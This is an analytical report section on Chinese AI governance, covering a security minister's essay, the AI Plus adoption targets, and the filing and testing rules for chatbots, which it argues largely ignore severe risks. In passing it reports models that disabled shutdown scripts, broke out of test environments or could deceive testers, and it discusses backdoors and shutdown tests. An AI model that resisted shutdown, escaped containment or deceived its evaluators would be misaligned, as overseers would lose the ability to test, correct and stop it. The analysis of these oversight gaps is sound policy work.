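Most of these risks come from people using AI against China. The fifth comes closest to loss of control because it includes automated decisions for which no one is clearly responsible. Chen also mentions open-source agent tools, such as one nicknamed "lobster" that became popular in early 2026, but he worries that outsiders could take over the permissions users give them. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) concluded that he sees the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

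Chen's remedies match this diagnosis. The first, according to UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*, is the party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and of data. He also wants a platform for supervising AI security, regular guidance on risks and more research into emerging dangers. These measures could in principle help with loss of control. But his remedies also include faster work on chips and software, national pools of data and more computing infrastructure, so he treats building more AI at home as part of the answer to AI risk.

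Chen's essay fits the state-control reading better than any other major statement. Its focus on spies is also what one would expect from a minister in charge of counter-espionage. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) describes an earlier essay he wrote in *Qiushi* on military AI, which was also about rivalry between great powers. Chen is a powerful official, and his list shows which dangers the security services take most seriously, but TC260's text shows that he doesn't speak for the whole state.

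Chen does agree with TC260 about growth. In a summary of Xi's thinking on AI, translated into English by Cowhig (2026), Chen calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". Calling security a baseline leaves room for stopping a dangerous project, but it also implies that any project that meets the requirement can go ahead at full speed.

### Does the message change with the audience?

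China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, reported Chen's essay in milder form. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) kept his attack on "hostile forces" and his concern for ideological security, but left out the names of the two American models and his demand for party leadership. Without that demand, his remedies began with better coordination between government departments, and anyone who read only this report would think him more like a conventional regulator than he is.

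Contrary to what the positioning reading predicts, foreigners mostly haven't heard the stronger warnings about loss of control. The Foreign Ministry cut the phrase from its summary of Xi's speech. In August Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, and in September another Chinese diplomat at the UN urged caution with military AI. The descriptions of models that disable shutdown scripts come from a standards committee, and the mention of risks to human survival comes from an expert commentary on the CAC's website.

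Chinese state media have also used the phrase for diplomatic purposes. In September, Beijing dismissed American calls for a slowdown, which *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) discusses alongside Chen's warnings. At the same time, a *Global Times* editorial argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a country that wants access to American technology.

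This comparison requires care because all the texts are public, and Chinese officials know that foreign analysts read them. TC260 printed an English translation of its third edition in the same document as the Chinese, so it is only partly a domestic text. Secret instructions to ministries and laboratories would be much better evidence of what officials tell each other, but outsiders don't have them.

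The other reason is that officials can sincerely worry about a risk and still give it low priority. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". The same seems to be true within the Chinese government. The CAC's experts write about AI that escapes human control, while Chen starts with political rumours.

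On this check, the priority reading does somewhat better than the positioning reading. The state-control reading explains Chen well but does not easily explain TC260's interest in deception and shutdown, which has little to do with what chatbots say about the party. All of this is weak evidence, because Beijing can easily publish a warning in either language.

### What the statements leave open

Chinese officials have become much more specific about the harm AI might do than about what they would give up to prevent it. In Shanghai, Xi promised to spread the technology through 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with six international groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He gave no number, deadline or responsible agency for the measures against loss of control.

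The warning system he wants also seems unfinished. More than a year after he asked the Politburo for it, TC260 was still writing about promoting its construction, and Chen was still calling for a supervision platform. Parts of it may already exist out of public view, but none of these statements describes a system that could detect a runaway model and shut it down.

None of the statements requires a Chinese developer to stop training a model or to withhold one that proves dangerous. TC260 offers only guidance, and it calls for studying norms for catastrophic risks but doesn't set them. Chen asks for faster progress on laws covering AI research, development and use, but a minister's essay has no legal force. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. If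 she is right, these changes will appear in rules written by the CAC and other agencies.

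## What the AI Plus initiative asks for, and where safety stands in it

In August 2025 the State Council set numerical targets for how fast AI should spread through China, but none for making it safe. Its AI Plus opinions, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (China's State Council, 2025), address safety in one of eight supporting measures and a few phrases elsewhere, and do not use the term "loss of control". This counts against the priority reading on the second check, which is where safety ranks in development plans. The evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a worried government could put its rules on dangerous models somewhere other than an industrial plan.

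### The targets

The State Council set goals for three dates:

- **2027:** new smart devices and AI agents have a "penetration rate" above 70%.
- **2030:** the rate exceeds 90%, and the "intelligent economy" is a major source of growth.
- **2035:** China has fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society". This goal has no number.

Smart devices here include phones, computers, cars, robots, home appliances and wearables.

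It is unclear what the 70% is a percentage of. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney noted that Beijing gave no guidance on how to measure it. In *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, the newsletter Geopolitechs took it to mean 70% of people, but it could also mean devices or firms. CSET's English translation of the target covers devices and agents, while Geopolitechs's adds "and other applications", which would make the target easier to reach.

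In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati calls the percentages aspirational and sees them as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. That seems right, because nobody can hold officials to targets that can't be measured, but officials can still use them to decide what to prioritize.

### Six areas and eight supports

The six areas of the AI Plus initiative are science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and global cooperation. The State Council wants more companionship apps, and it wants AI used in crop breeding, classrooms, medical diagnosis, public tenders and research methods in philosophy.

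The eight supports are models, data, computing power, a better environment for applications, open source, talent, policy and law, and security. Under open source, the State Council encourages universities to count contributions towards students' course credits and academics' achievements, and it wants "internationally influential" projects. Xi's praise of open source in Shanghai therefore repeated a domestic policy that was eleven months old.

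Two of the supports show how the drafters thought about risk. One is a system for assessing models' capabilities in order to improve them, with no mention of finding dangerous ones. The other is a set of rules that tolerate trial and error in applications, which makes sense for factory scheduling software, where a mistake loses an afternoon's production, but less sense for a system whose mistakes people can't reverse.

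### Every mention of safety

The table locates the safety provisions in CSET's translation.

| Place in the opinions | What the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Part I, general requirements | "Security and controllability", the last of five working principles |
| Item 5(1), government services | "Safe, steady, and orderly" use of AI in government |
| Item 5(2), public security | AI for disaster warnings, policing and the control of online information |
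| Item 6(2), global governance | Joint assessment of application risks, so that AI stays "safe, reliable, and controllable" |
| Item 9, computing power | A supply of computing power that is secure as well as cheap |
| Item 13, policy and law | Better laws, ethics codes, security assessments and filing |
| Item 14, security | Protection against opaque models, hallucinations and bias; monitoring, warning and emergency response |

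Item 5(2) is mostly about using AI to keep order, so it says little about keeping AI safe. The AI Plus initiative also calls for assessments of the risk to jobs and for research into how AI affects human judgement.

Item 14 comes closest to what safety researchers want. In English it is two sentences and about 90 words long, roughly the length of the paragraph on open source. Its provisions on monitoring, warning and emergency response repeat what Xi told the Politburo four months earlier. It includes no deadline, required test or capability level at which a developer must stop.

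Most of the growth provisions are as vague as the safety provisions. The State Council gave no numbers for chips, datasets or farm robots, and its only two percentages both measure adoption. In both areas, it tells officials to "strengthen" and "improve" nearly everything. The contrast is therefore mainly between the spread of AI, which has numerical targets with dates, and everything else.

The opinions assign little specific responsibility for either safety or development. They name only the NDRC, which coordinates the whole programme, and require "all regions and departments" to carry it out. No agency is specifically responsible for item 14, on safety, and the CAC is not mentioned. The same is true of open source and chips, but the NDRC's main business is growth. When an NDRC official listed five next steps in an interview translated by Geopolitechs, managing risks came last.

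### From Beijing to the factory floor

Two weeks after the State Council published the opinions, Li Lecheng, the head of MIIT, announced that his ministry would write a plan for manufacturing. According to the Hong Kong news service etnet, he called AI a compulsory exam question rather than an optional one. The NDRC followed with a roadmap for devices and agents, which MLex covered in *China lays out plan to boost smart terminals, AI agents*. In January 2026 MIIT and seven other bodies published the "AI + Manufacturing" opinions. CSET's translation gives these goals for 2027:

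- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing
- 1,000 advanced industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical applications for other firms to copy
- 1,000 benchmark companies
- two or three companies with global influence that dominate their ecosystems

All of these are counts, which the ministries used to replace a rate that nobody could measure. An official can report 1,000 agents without knowing how much work they do.

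Provinces and cities write their own measures, and the ministries encourage them to give companies "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers" that cut the cost of using AI. Local officials may push AI Plus too hard. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer describes how local governments raced to build data centres to meet earlier targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. The NDRC official warned against "herd-like behavior" on AI Plus, and Arcesati notes that many of the local governments joining in are short of cash.

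The ministries want state-owned companies to go first and open their operations to AI developers. Charles Sun of Yale, also writing for DigiChina, says the state influences private companies by making it cheapest to follow the plan, without ordering them to build a particular model. He points to a Finance Ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20% discount when agencies compare bids. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips also reportedly get up to 50% off their power bills.

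An appendix guides manufacturers through adopting AI. Managers assess their equipment, choose an application, decide how to measure success, pick a model and try it in real production. When choosing a model, they should treat security as an important consideration and check the model's origin and flaws. According to World Journal's *AI領航… 中國累計建4.3萬智能工廠 樹立轉型標竿*, one steel plant in Nanjing now uses 165 models on its production lines, and the company puts the benefit at more than 500 million yuan.

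The manufacturing opinions contain 21 measures, according to People's Daily Online's *China steps up efforts to advance AI-assisted manufacturing*, and two are about security. The ministries want protection for training data, detection of inputs designed to fool a model, and guidelines for reporting and sharing information about risks. They also propose identity checks and access controls for agents, which would be useful against loss of control, but list them under new kinds of business. The opinions set a target for the number of agents but not for how many have been tested.

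The CAC is among the issuing bodies this time, and CSET lists it second, ahead of the NDRC. If that order follows the signatures, it suggests that the regulator had real influence. MIIT has also become more careful about agents. In October 2026 it said that companies should validate industrial agents prudently and roll each one out only once it is mature, according to etnet. Any factory owner would share this concern about reliability, but the ministry is applying it to products that it has a target for.

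### The Five-Year Plan, money and computing power

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 made AI Plus part of China's overall programme to 2030. Martin Chorzempa, writing for DigiChina, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. AI Safety in China notes that the earlier plan treated AI mainly as frontier research, while the new one is mostly about putting it to productive use.

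The planners are still interested in frontier AI. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, in EUCLERA's English translation, calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" and for feasibility studies of very large computing clusters. AI Safety in China points out that the Chinese term for general AI doesn't necessarily mean a system that matches humans at everything. The word "exploring" also doesn't commit the planners to a date.

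Safety gets more space than in the previous plan. The planners want risks managed throughout an AI system's life cycle, and stronger algorithm registration and security assessment. But the only specific dangers they name in the main passage on AI regulation are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Li Lecheng spoke more broadly at the legislature's session that month, singling out safety and saying AI must remain under people's control.

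Readers of the Plan disagree about its tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found it "remarkably subdued". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) stressed its promise of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other technologies. The Plan's text supports both views, as is common in documents that dozens of agencies must follow.

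The State Council gave AI Plus no budget of its own. The ministries point manufacturers to existing funds and a national AI investment fund, but give no amounts. The largest sums on record are for related purposes. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report of up to 500 billion yuan in extra subsidies for semiconductor companies. Small and medium technology firms of all kinds owed banks 3.63 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, according to Paul Triolo in DigiChina. Neither the AI Plus opinions nor the manufacturing opinions set aside a sum for any purpose, including research on severe risks.

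MIIT put China's computing power for AI at 1,590 EFLOPS in January 2026, as UDN reported in *陸AI產業 規模逾1.2兆人民幣*. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. The total doesn't show what the computers are used for. Chips that run factory inspection software can often also help train a more powerful model, so public money for spreading AI may also pay for advancing it.

### Progress towards 70%

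Depending on which official figure is used, China has either already passed the 2027 target or is less than halfway to it. In July 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said that AI penetration in key industries had exceeded 80%, according to etnet's *發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%，「十五五」強化模型、算力等關鍵技術攻關* (2026). In December, MIIT said that just over 30% of larger manufacturers used AI, as CCTV News reported in *6600家、超1.2万亿元！我国人工智能产业规模迈上新台阶* (2026). The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) had published the same figure in August.

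The two agencies are presumably counting different things. An industry may count as penetrated when some of its firms use AI, or the NDRC may have chosen industries that were already advanced. Global Times' *China’s high AI penetration offers a new perspective on global industrial cooperation* repeated the 80% without explaining it.

A third measure is the number of people using generative AI. China had 602 million users in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, up 25.2 percentage points in a year, according to People's Daily Online (2026). Another rise of that size would take the share to 68% by the end of 2026, but adoption usually slows once the keenest users have joined. Using a chatbot is also very different from having an agent do one's job.

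Other figures point to growth but are inconclusive. Companies shipped more than 100 million AI phones, computers and similar devices in the first half of 2026. China had about 43,000 smart factories in 2025, and the technology site IT Home put the number at more than 56,000 by November 2026. But MIIT valued the core AI industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan in both January and December 2026, so either the industry barely grew or officials reused an old estimate.

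The officials who announced these figures gave no comparable ones for safety, such as the number of models tested or warnings issued. At the NDRC's press conference in November, Wang discussed job losses, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, privacy and emotional dependence on AI. IT Home's account does not mention loss of control, which Xi had raised in Shanghai more than three months earlier. The NDRC, which runs AI Plus, seems to have felt less need than TC260 to repeat his warning.

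### Does AI Plus show indifference to safety?

A government can spread AI by putting existing kinds of models to work in more places, without advancing the frontier, which means building models that can do things no earlier model could. Most worries about loss of control concern frontier models. A camera that finds cracks in steel doesn't pose that risk, so a government could fear the most capable models and still want that camera in every steel mill.

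Much of AI Plus fits this description. The manufacturing opinions call for small, lightweight models, and their appendix encourages firms to try better prompts before retraining anything. Bai Chong-En, a Tsinghua University economist and political adviser, says that investment in foundation models should continue but that finding uses for them matters more, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI milk tea' a taste of new smart economy* (2026). Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina that general AI appears in the Five-Year Plan but not in the government's 2026 work report. She thinks officials have told companies that pursuing general AI should not be China's only approach. If so, AI Plus may, whatever Beijing's reasons, even reduce the danger by drawing engineers into factories and hospitals.

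But the State Council also asked for new model architectures, better training methods and breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Chorzempa sees a strong resemblance to the American AI plan, since both governments want to speed up development and diffusion together, and both favour open-source AI despite its risks. Development and diffusion are hardest to separate for agents, because sales of current agents help pay for the development of later ones. Customers will pay more for an agent that can work longer without supervision and use more tools, and the manufacturing opinions ask for industrial equipment with more "autonomous decision-making". These abilities are useful, but they also make a misbehaving agent hard to stop.

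Wide adoption would also make it harder to restrict AI later. In 2023, withdrawing a popular model would mostly have inconvenienced people who used it for tasks like writing emails. If the CAC found in 2030 that a popular model had learned to deceive its testers, and AI adoption had reached 90% by whatever measure the State Council uses, withdrawing the model could halt production lines and close government service desks. Officials who had met their adoption targets would then have strong reason to ask for a delay. A government that expected to need to withdraw models would have reason to plan replacements and manual backups now. The AI Plus opinions call for emergency response but don't mention replacements or manual backups.

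However, dependence on AI could give Beijing a motive to regulate it strictly, as governments do with aircraft and power stations because so many people depend on them. The reporting guidelines and access controls in the manufacturing opinions might be the beginnings of such a system. This argument is stronger for frequent, visible failures than for the failure of a model that had previously behaved perfectly in the factory.

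AI Plus is therefore good evidence that Beijing puts growth first, but only weak evidence that it doesn't care about severe risks. Suppose, for illustration, that a worried government has a 70% chance of writing an industrial plan with only general safety clauses, and a government that is merely positioning has a 90% chance. Starting from even odds, such a plan lowers the probability of the priority reading from 50% to about 44%. The provisions on policing and online information fit the state-control reading, but the party would want them under any of the three readings.

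## What Chinese law requires before a powerful model is released

A Chinese company must file a chatbot with the CAC before releasing it to the public, and nearly all the tests for that filing concern whether its answers are acceptable. No published rule requires the company to assess whether its model could help build a biological weapon, break into a power company's network or resist a shutdown. China so far fits the state-control reading best on the third check, whether binding rules cover severe risks. Officials are drafting a mandatory standard for agents, which could change that.

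A hypothetical company in Hangzhou has a new model with two trillion parameters. The model writes excellent code and can work for hours as an agent, and the company wants to offer it to the Chinese public.

### Research and internal use

The main rule is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. It covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including those that other firms access through an API. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public.

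The Hangzhou company can therefore train its model, test it and let its own engineers run it as an agent without filing anything under the Measures. It could apparently also sell the model without filing, as long as it sold only to foreigners. The Measures don't mention publishing a model's weights, so a laboratory that put its weights on a foreign website and ran no service in China would not seem to need to file. But a laboratory that also runs a public chatbot in China has to file that chatbot.

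The exemption makes sense for a rule about information, because a model that no outsider can use won't spread rumours. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang describe the Measures as a response to the risks of public-facing services. But the exemption is less suited to loss of control, which can happen during testing, long before a developer has a product to file. TC260's third framework describes models that broke out of test environments and into real systems.

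Ethics rules do apply to research. MIIT and other agencies published a draft in August 2025 and the final measures in April 2026. The draft covered AI research and development that could affect health, safety or public order, according to Barbara Li of the law firm Reed Smith, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A company's own ethics committee or an outside centre would review each project. Some projects, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems, would also need a second review by experts, according to *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a law-firm survey published by Mondaq.

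That second review is the closest these rules come to a safety check on a model still in development. But under the draft, reviewers were to prioritize matters such as bias, robustness and record-keeping. A committee could approve a project on those grounds without anyone having tried to make the model do something dangerous.

### The filing

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which include general chatbots. The obligation depends on how far the service could influence the public, regardless of the model's size or capabilities.

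TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, set out how to do the assessment. A company could assess itself or hire an outside agency. Each provision had to be marked as conforming, not conforming or not applicable, with an explanation of any failures. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance had to sign the report, which went to the regulator with the filing. A company that built its service on another company's foundation model had to use one already filed with the regulator.

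In November 2025 a national standard on the same subject took effect, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025. Some of the companies that take the test helped draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud. The standard is only recommended, but the CAC uses it when reviewing filings.

Singer and Sheehan report that the CAC also audited companies' models itself, using specialised teams that focused strongly on whether the models responded appropriately to politically sensitive questions. The number of new generative AI services on file still rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan take the faster approvals as a sign that officials have become more confident that they can control what chatbots say.

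### The test in numbers

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The company writes its own test questions, at least 2,000 in total, and updates them every month.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, sex, age | 50 |
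| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, loss of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Unfitness for specialised services | 2 | Wrong or useless medical answers | 20 |

Assessors draw at least 1,000 of these questions for a manual check of the model's answers and at least 1,000 for an automated check with tools such as keyword filters. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

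Two more question sets, each with at least 500 questions, test when the model refuses to answer. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each set. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other topics, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about China.

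The company must reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". In the reference method, assessors then check at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96% of these must be clean. They also run at least 10% of all the data through automated tools, and 98% of that sample must pass. The company also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly.

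All these figures were already in TC260-003, but some now have a weaker status. The list of risks was "normative" in 2024 and is "for reference" in the national standard. The two refusal rates have moved to a reference appendix, but the 90% pass rate remains a requirement in the main text. In the introduction to its translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation standard, CSET says it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

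### What a passing model has proved

Suppose the Hangzhou model gives acceptable answers to 930 of 1,000 questions (93%). It also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%) and 12 of the 300 it should answer (4%). With these scores, it passes.

On political content, the CAC has learned that the model seldom calls for separatism or insults an ethnic group, and that it will talk about Chinese history when a user asks. If the assessors drew their questions at random, the margin of error on the 93% is less than two percentage points, so the model would very probably pass on the whole question bank too.

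The CAC has learned much less about weapons. The 31 risks do not include help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. An assessor could treat a bomb recipe as promoting terrorism, or as content that other laws prohibit, so the model has probably learned to refuse crude requests. But a user who wants to make a nerve agent can ask a series of technical chemistry questions, and none of the answers would look like propaganda.

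A model could pass despite such a failure even if the company tested for it. Suppose the company chose to include 20 questions about nerve agents among its 2,000. A random draw of 1,000 questions would contain about ten of them. If the model gave full instructions every time, its score would fall from 93% to about 92%. It would still pass, because the 90% minimum applies to the average across all the risks, and no risk has a separate minimum.

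Judging a model by its average performance is reasonable for political slips. As Singer and Sheehan point out, a chatbot's forbidden answer about Taiwan reaches one user, so it threatens the party less than a viral post does. An average is less suitable for questions about weapons, because one useful answer to the wrong person may be enough to cause serious harm.

The test also mostly leaves out cyberattacks. Assessors check answers for unacceptable content but don't measure how well the model finds flaws in other people's software. The standard requires companies to watch for malicious inputs and audit their code, which helps protect the model from hackers but does little to protect others from cyberattacks carried out with it.

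The test shows least about autonomy because assessors only ask questions and grade the replies. They don't give the model a computer and a long task, then order it to stop. A model might answer every question acceptably and still disable a shutdown script that interfered with its work, as some models described in TC260's third framework reportedly did. The standard also calls for companies to check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. These checks are useful, but a model can resist shutdown even if nobody has planted a trigger.

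TC260 told companies in an earlier document, TC260-003, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 national standard has no such clause.

The change mattered less than it might seem, because TC260's assessment covered chapters 5 to 8 of its document and the clause was in chapter 4, so companies never had to prove that they had followed it. The drafters may also have thought that the subject belonged in the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which came out six months after TC260-003. Still, a government that was growing more worried about severe risks would be expected to add them to the tests, but the drafters removed them from the testing document altogether.

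### After the launch

Once the chatbot is public, the company is legally responsible for the chatbot's output as if the company had produced it. It must stop illegal output, retrain the model to prevent a repeat and report the incident to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law, protect users' personal information, handle complaints and keep children from relying on the service too much. Inspectors can ask how the algorithm works and where the training data came from. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

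The company has to assess the model again after an important update. This is a sensible rule for a product that changes every few weeks, but the second assessment covers the same risks as the first.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label what their models produce. According to IAPP, chatbots, AI writing, synthetic voices and swapped faces need visible labels, while other content needs hidden ones, such as watermarks. Platforms must look for unlabelled AI material and alert users to it. Companies that ignore the rules risk fines, suspension and the loss of their business permits. Labels can reduce deception by deepfakes, but they don't make a model less able to attack a network.

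China has required prompt reports of incidents since 2025, though only to officials. According to Mondaq, CAC rules give ordinary network operators four hours to report a cybersecurity incident in the second-lowest of four grades or higher. In September 2025, TC260 added a guide for generative AI services, which gives serious violations of core socialist values and large data leaks as examples of incidents at that level. A company should report such incidents at once if they happen five times in 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or might have a bad influence on society.

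If a model escaped from its test environment and damaged somebody's network, that would presumably count as a cybersecurity incident, but a failed escape attempt might not, although safety researchers would very much want to know about it.

The CAC enforces these rules. In 2025 it ran a national campaign against AI misuse, and unfiled models were among the first targets. In Shanghai, websites and AI platforms under the local regulator's guidance had removed more than 820,000 pieces of illegal material and over 2,700 offending agents by June 2025. Mondaq found that penalties nationwide were mainly for unacceptable content and missing filings, so companies have good reason to focus their compliance staff on those two areas.

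### Newer rules on companions and agents

China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The article supports AI development and also calls for better ethics rules, risk monitoring and assessment. No other Chinese text on AI risk has more legal force, but the article doesn't set a test that a model must pass before release. It matters mainly because agencies can cite it when they write stricter rules.

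Rules on human-like services, such as companionship apps, took effect in July 2026. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) describes the December 2025 draft, which would require providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, watch for extreme distress and let a person take over the conversation if necessary. Providers would also need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. They would have to carry out a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The CAC is clearly willing to set numerical thresholds, but these are based on the number of users rather than on what a model can do.

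The May 2026 policy on agents comes much closer to addressing severe risks. It names "operational loss of control" as a danger and calls on developers to improve their ability to detect improper behaviour by agents, intervene, block it and recover afterwards. The Hangzhou company would need all these abilities if its agent went wrong. The policy also says that users should know what an agent has decided by itself and keep the final say. But it is a joint policy of three agencies, not a departmental rule, so a company that ignored it would not face a penalty under the policy itself.

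Officials have begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia. Once the standard is in force, an agent that failed it could not legally go on the market. Its effect will depend largely on what it tests. Requiring logs and limited permissions would prevent many ordinary accidents. If the standard required proof that an agent stops on command, even when that means failing its task, it would be the first binding Chinese test aimed directly at loss of control.

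| Text | Legal force | What it covers of severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, 2025 | Law | Risk monitoring and assessment in general terms |
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Departmental rule | Nothing specific |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard, applied through the filing | Checks for backdoors |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Agency measures, backed by a mandatory standard | Nothing specific |
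| Incident guide for generative AI, 2025 | Guidance | Reports to officials, mainly about content and data |
| AI ethics review measures, 2026 | Measures of ten agencies | Expert review of some highly autonomous systems, in the draft |
| Rules on human-like services, 2026 | Departmental rule | Nothing specific; they address psychological harm |
| Policy on agents, May 2026 | Policy, without penalties of its own | "Operational loss of control" |
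| Agent safety standard | None yet; mandatory once in force | Depends on the final tests |

### The general law and the missing tests

China still had no national law specifically on AI in early November 2026, Caixin reported. The NDRC had just promised to speed up work on "basic, comprehensive" legislation. Singer and Sheehan found that Beijing had put off an earlier plan for such a law after ChatGPT appeared, because it wanted its companies to catch up. On 6 November the legislature's standing committee adopted new laws, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). None was about AI, though the committee did ratify the agreement that set up WAICO.

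The tests have not changed much since Xi's speech in Shanghai, although Kendra Schaefer had expected the speech to lead to more capability testing before release. In October the American research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that Beijing's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found no mandatory duties linked to a model's capabilities, and no requirement that frontier developers conduct or publish risk assessments based on them. In July, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group had similarly called China's requirements on foundation models "modest" in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

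Richard Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that the authorities had also begun to build a safety benchmark for large models. His report came four days before Xi's speech, so the speech can't have prompted the project. Its stated concerns included data leaks and hallucinations, which are everyday problems for users rather than catastrophic risks such as biological weapons.

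The NDRC's plans go further. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng promised safety standards covering AI systems from development to operation, according to *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* on the Vietnamese site Báo Mới. He said that developers and operators must be open about safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. If an agency turned that into a rule, companies would have to publish what they now report only to officials. Standards for development could also cover research, which the Interim Measures leave out. But Wang also promised to ease compliance through transition periods and schemes that let industries experiment and make mistakes.

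Another draft, from the National Data Administration in late November, is more like the older rules. It tells AI companies not to generate content that endangers national security, infringes other people's rights or departs from mainstream values, etnet reported. A company that had obeyed the law and taken reasonable precautions could argue for reduced liability. This could encourage companies to take precautions, but it would also make it more important for regulators to define which ones are reasonable for a very capable model.

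China's domestic rules lack a capability threshold, a level of skill or computing power at which extra duties begin. With one, the Hangzhou company would face more tests than a firm with a small customer-service bot. Now the two face much the same tests if both offer public chatbots. China's draft export controls of October 2026 do set limits based on computing power, parameter counts and the ability to escape sandboxes, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, but those limits don't address what is safe to run within the country.

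The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents to regulators. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report safety incidents to the state. None of the three laws requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

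China therefore has stronger control over whether a model is released, but its required tests are less relevant to dangerous capabilities. The CAC could add a weapons section to the question bank with its own pass mark, require agents to complete a shutdown exercise, and reject the filing of any model that failed. The obstacle seems to be priorities more than administrative capacity, although good tests of dangerous capabilities are hard to design, and regulators everywhere are still learning how.

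The absence of mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities counts against the priority reading, though less heavily while officials are drafting the agent standard.

### The chatbots that waited in 2023

Beijing's filing system has delayed product releases before. In 2023 Chinese companies waited months to release their chatbots while the CAC finished the Interim Measures, and several major ones came out soon after the rules took effect in August, according to Channel NewsAsia. Baidu had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot in March, a month before the CAC published its draft rules. Some companies may have waited by choice, because launching under unfinished rules was risky.

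The delay came at a bad time for China. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind, and Singer and Sheehan note that youth unemployment reached 21.3% that June. The government wanted growth and a success in AI but still let months pass without a general launch, which counts as giving something up under the fifth check.

But the CAC was almost certainly worried about content. The first duty in the Interim Measures' list of principles is to uphold core socialist values, followed by bans on subversion and separatism. Nothing in the text deals with weapons or escape, and few people in 2023 thought that a Chinese chatbot could cause mass casualties or evade its operators. The delay is good evidence for the state-control reading, since Beijing accepted the drawbacks of waiting to keep its authority over information. It is also evidence that the CAC could stop a dangerous model if its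 leaders wanted it to.

Even that willingness had limits, since the CAC softened its draft within three months under pressure from companies and scholars in a troubled economy. A regulator that wanted to hold back the Hangzhou model over a severe risk would probably face stronger pressure of the same kind, because AI Plus has since given every ministry and province a reason to want powerful models in use. If the CAC delayed a leading Chinese model because it had helped testers design a pathogen, that would be much stronger evidence for the priority reading than the 2023 delay.

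## How Chinese developers and research institutes handle severe risks

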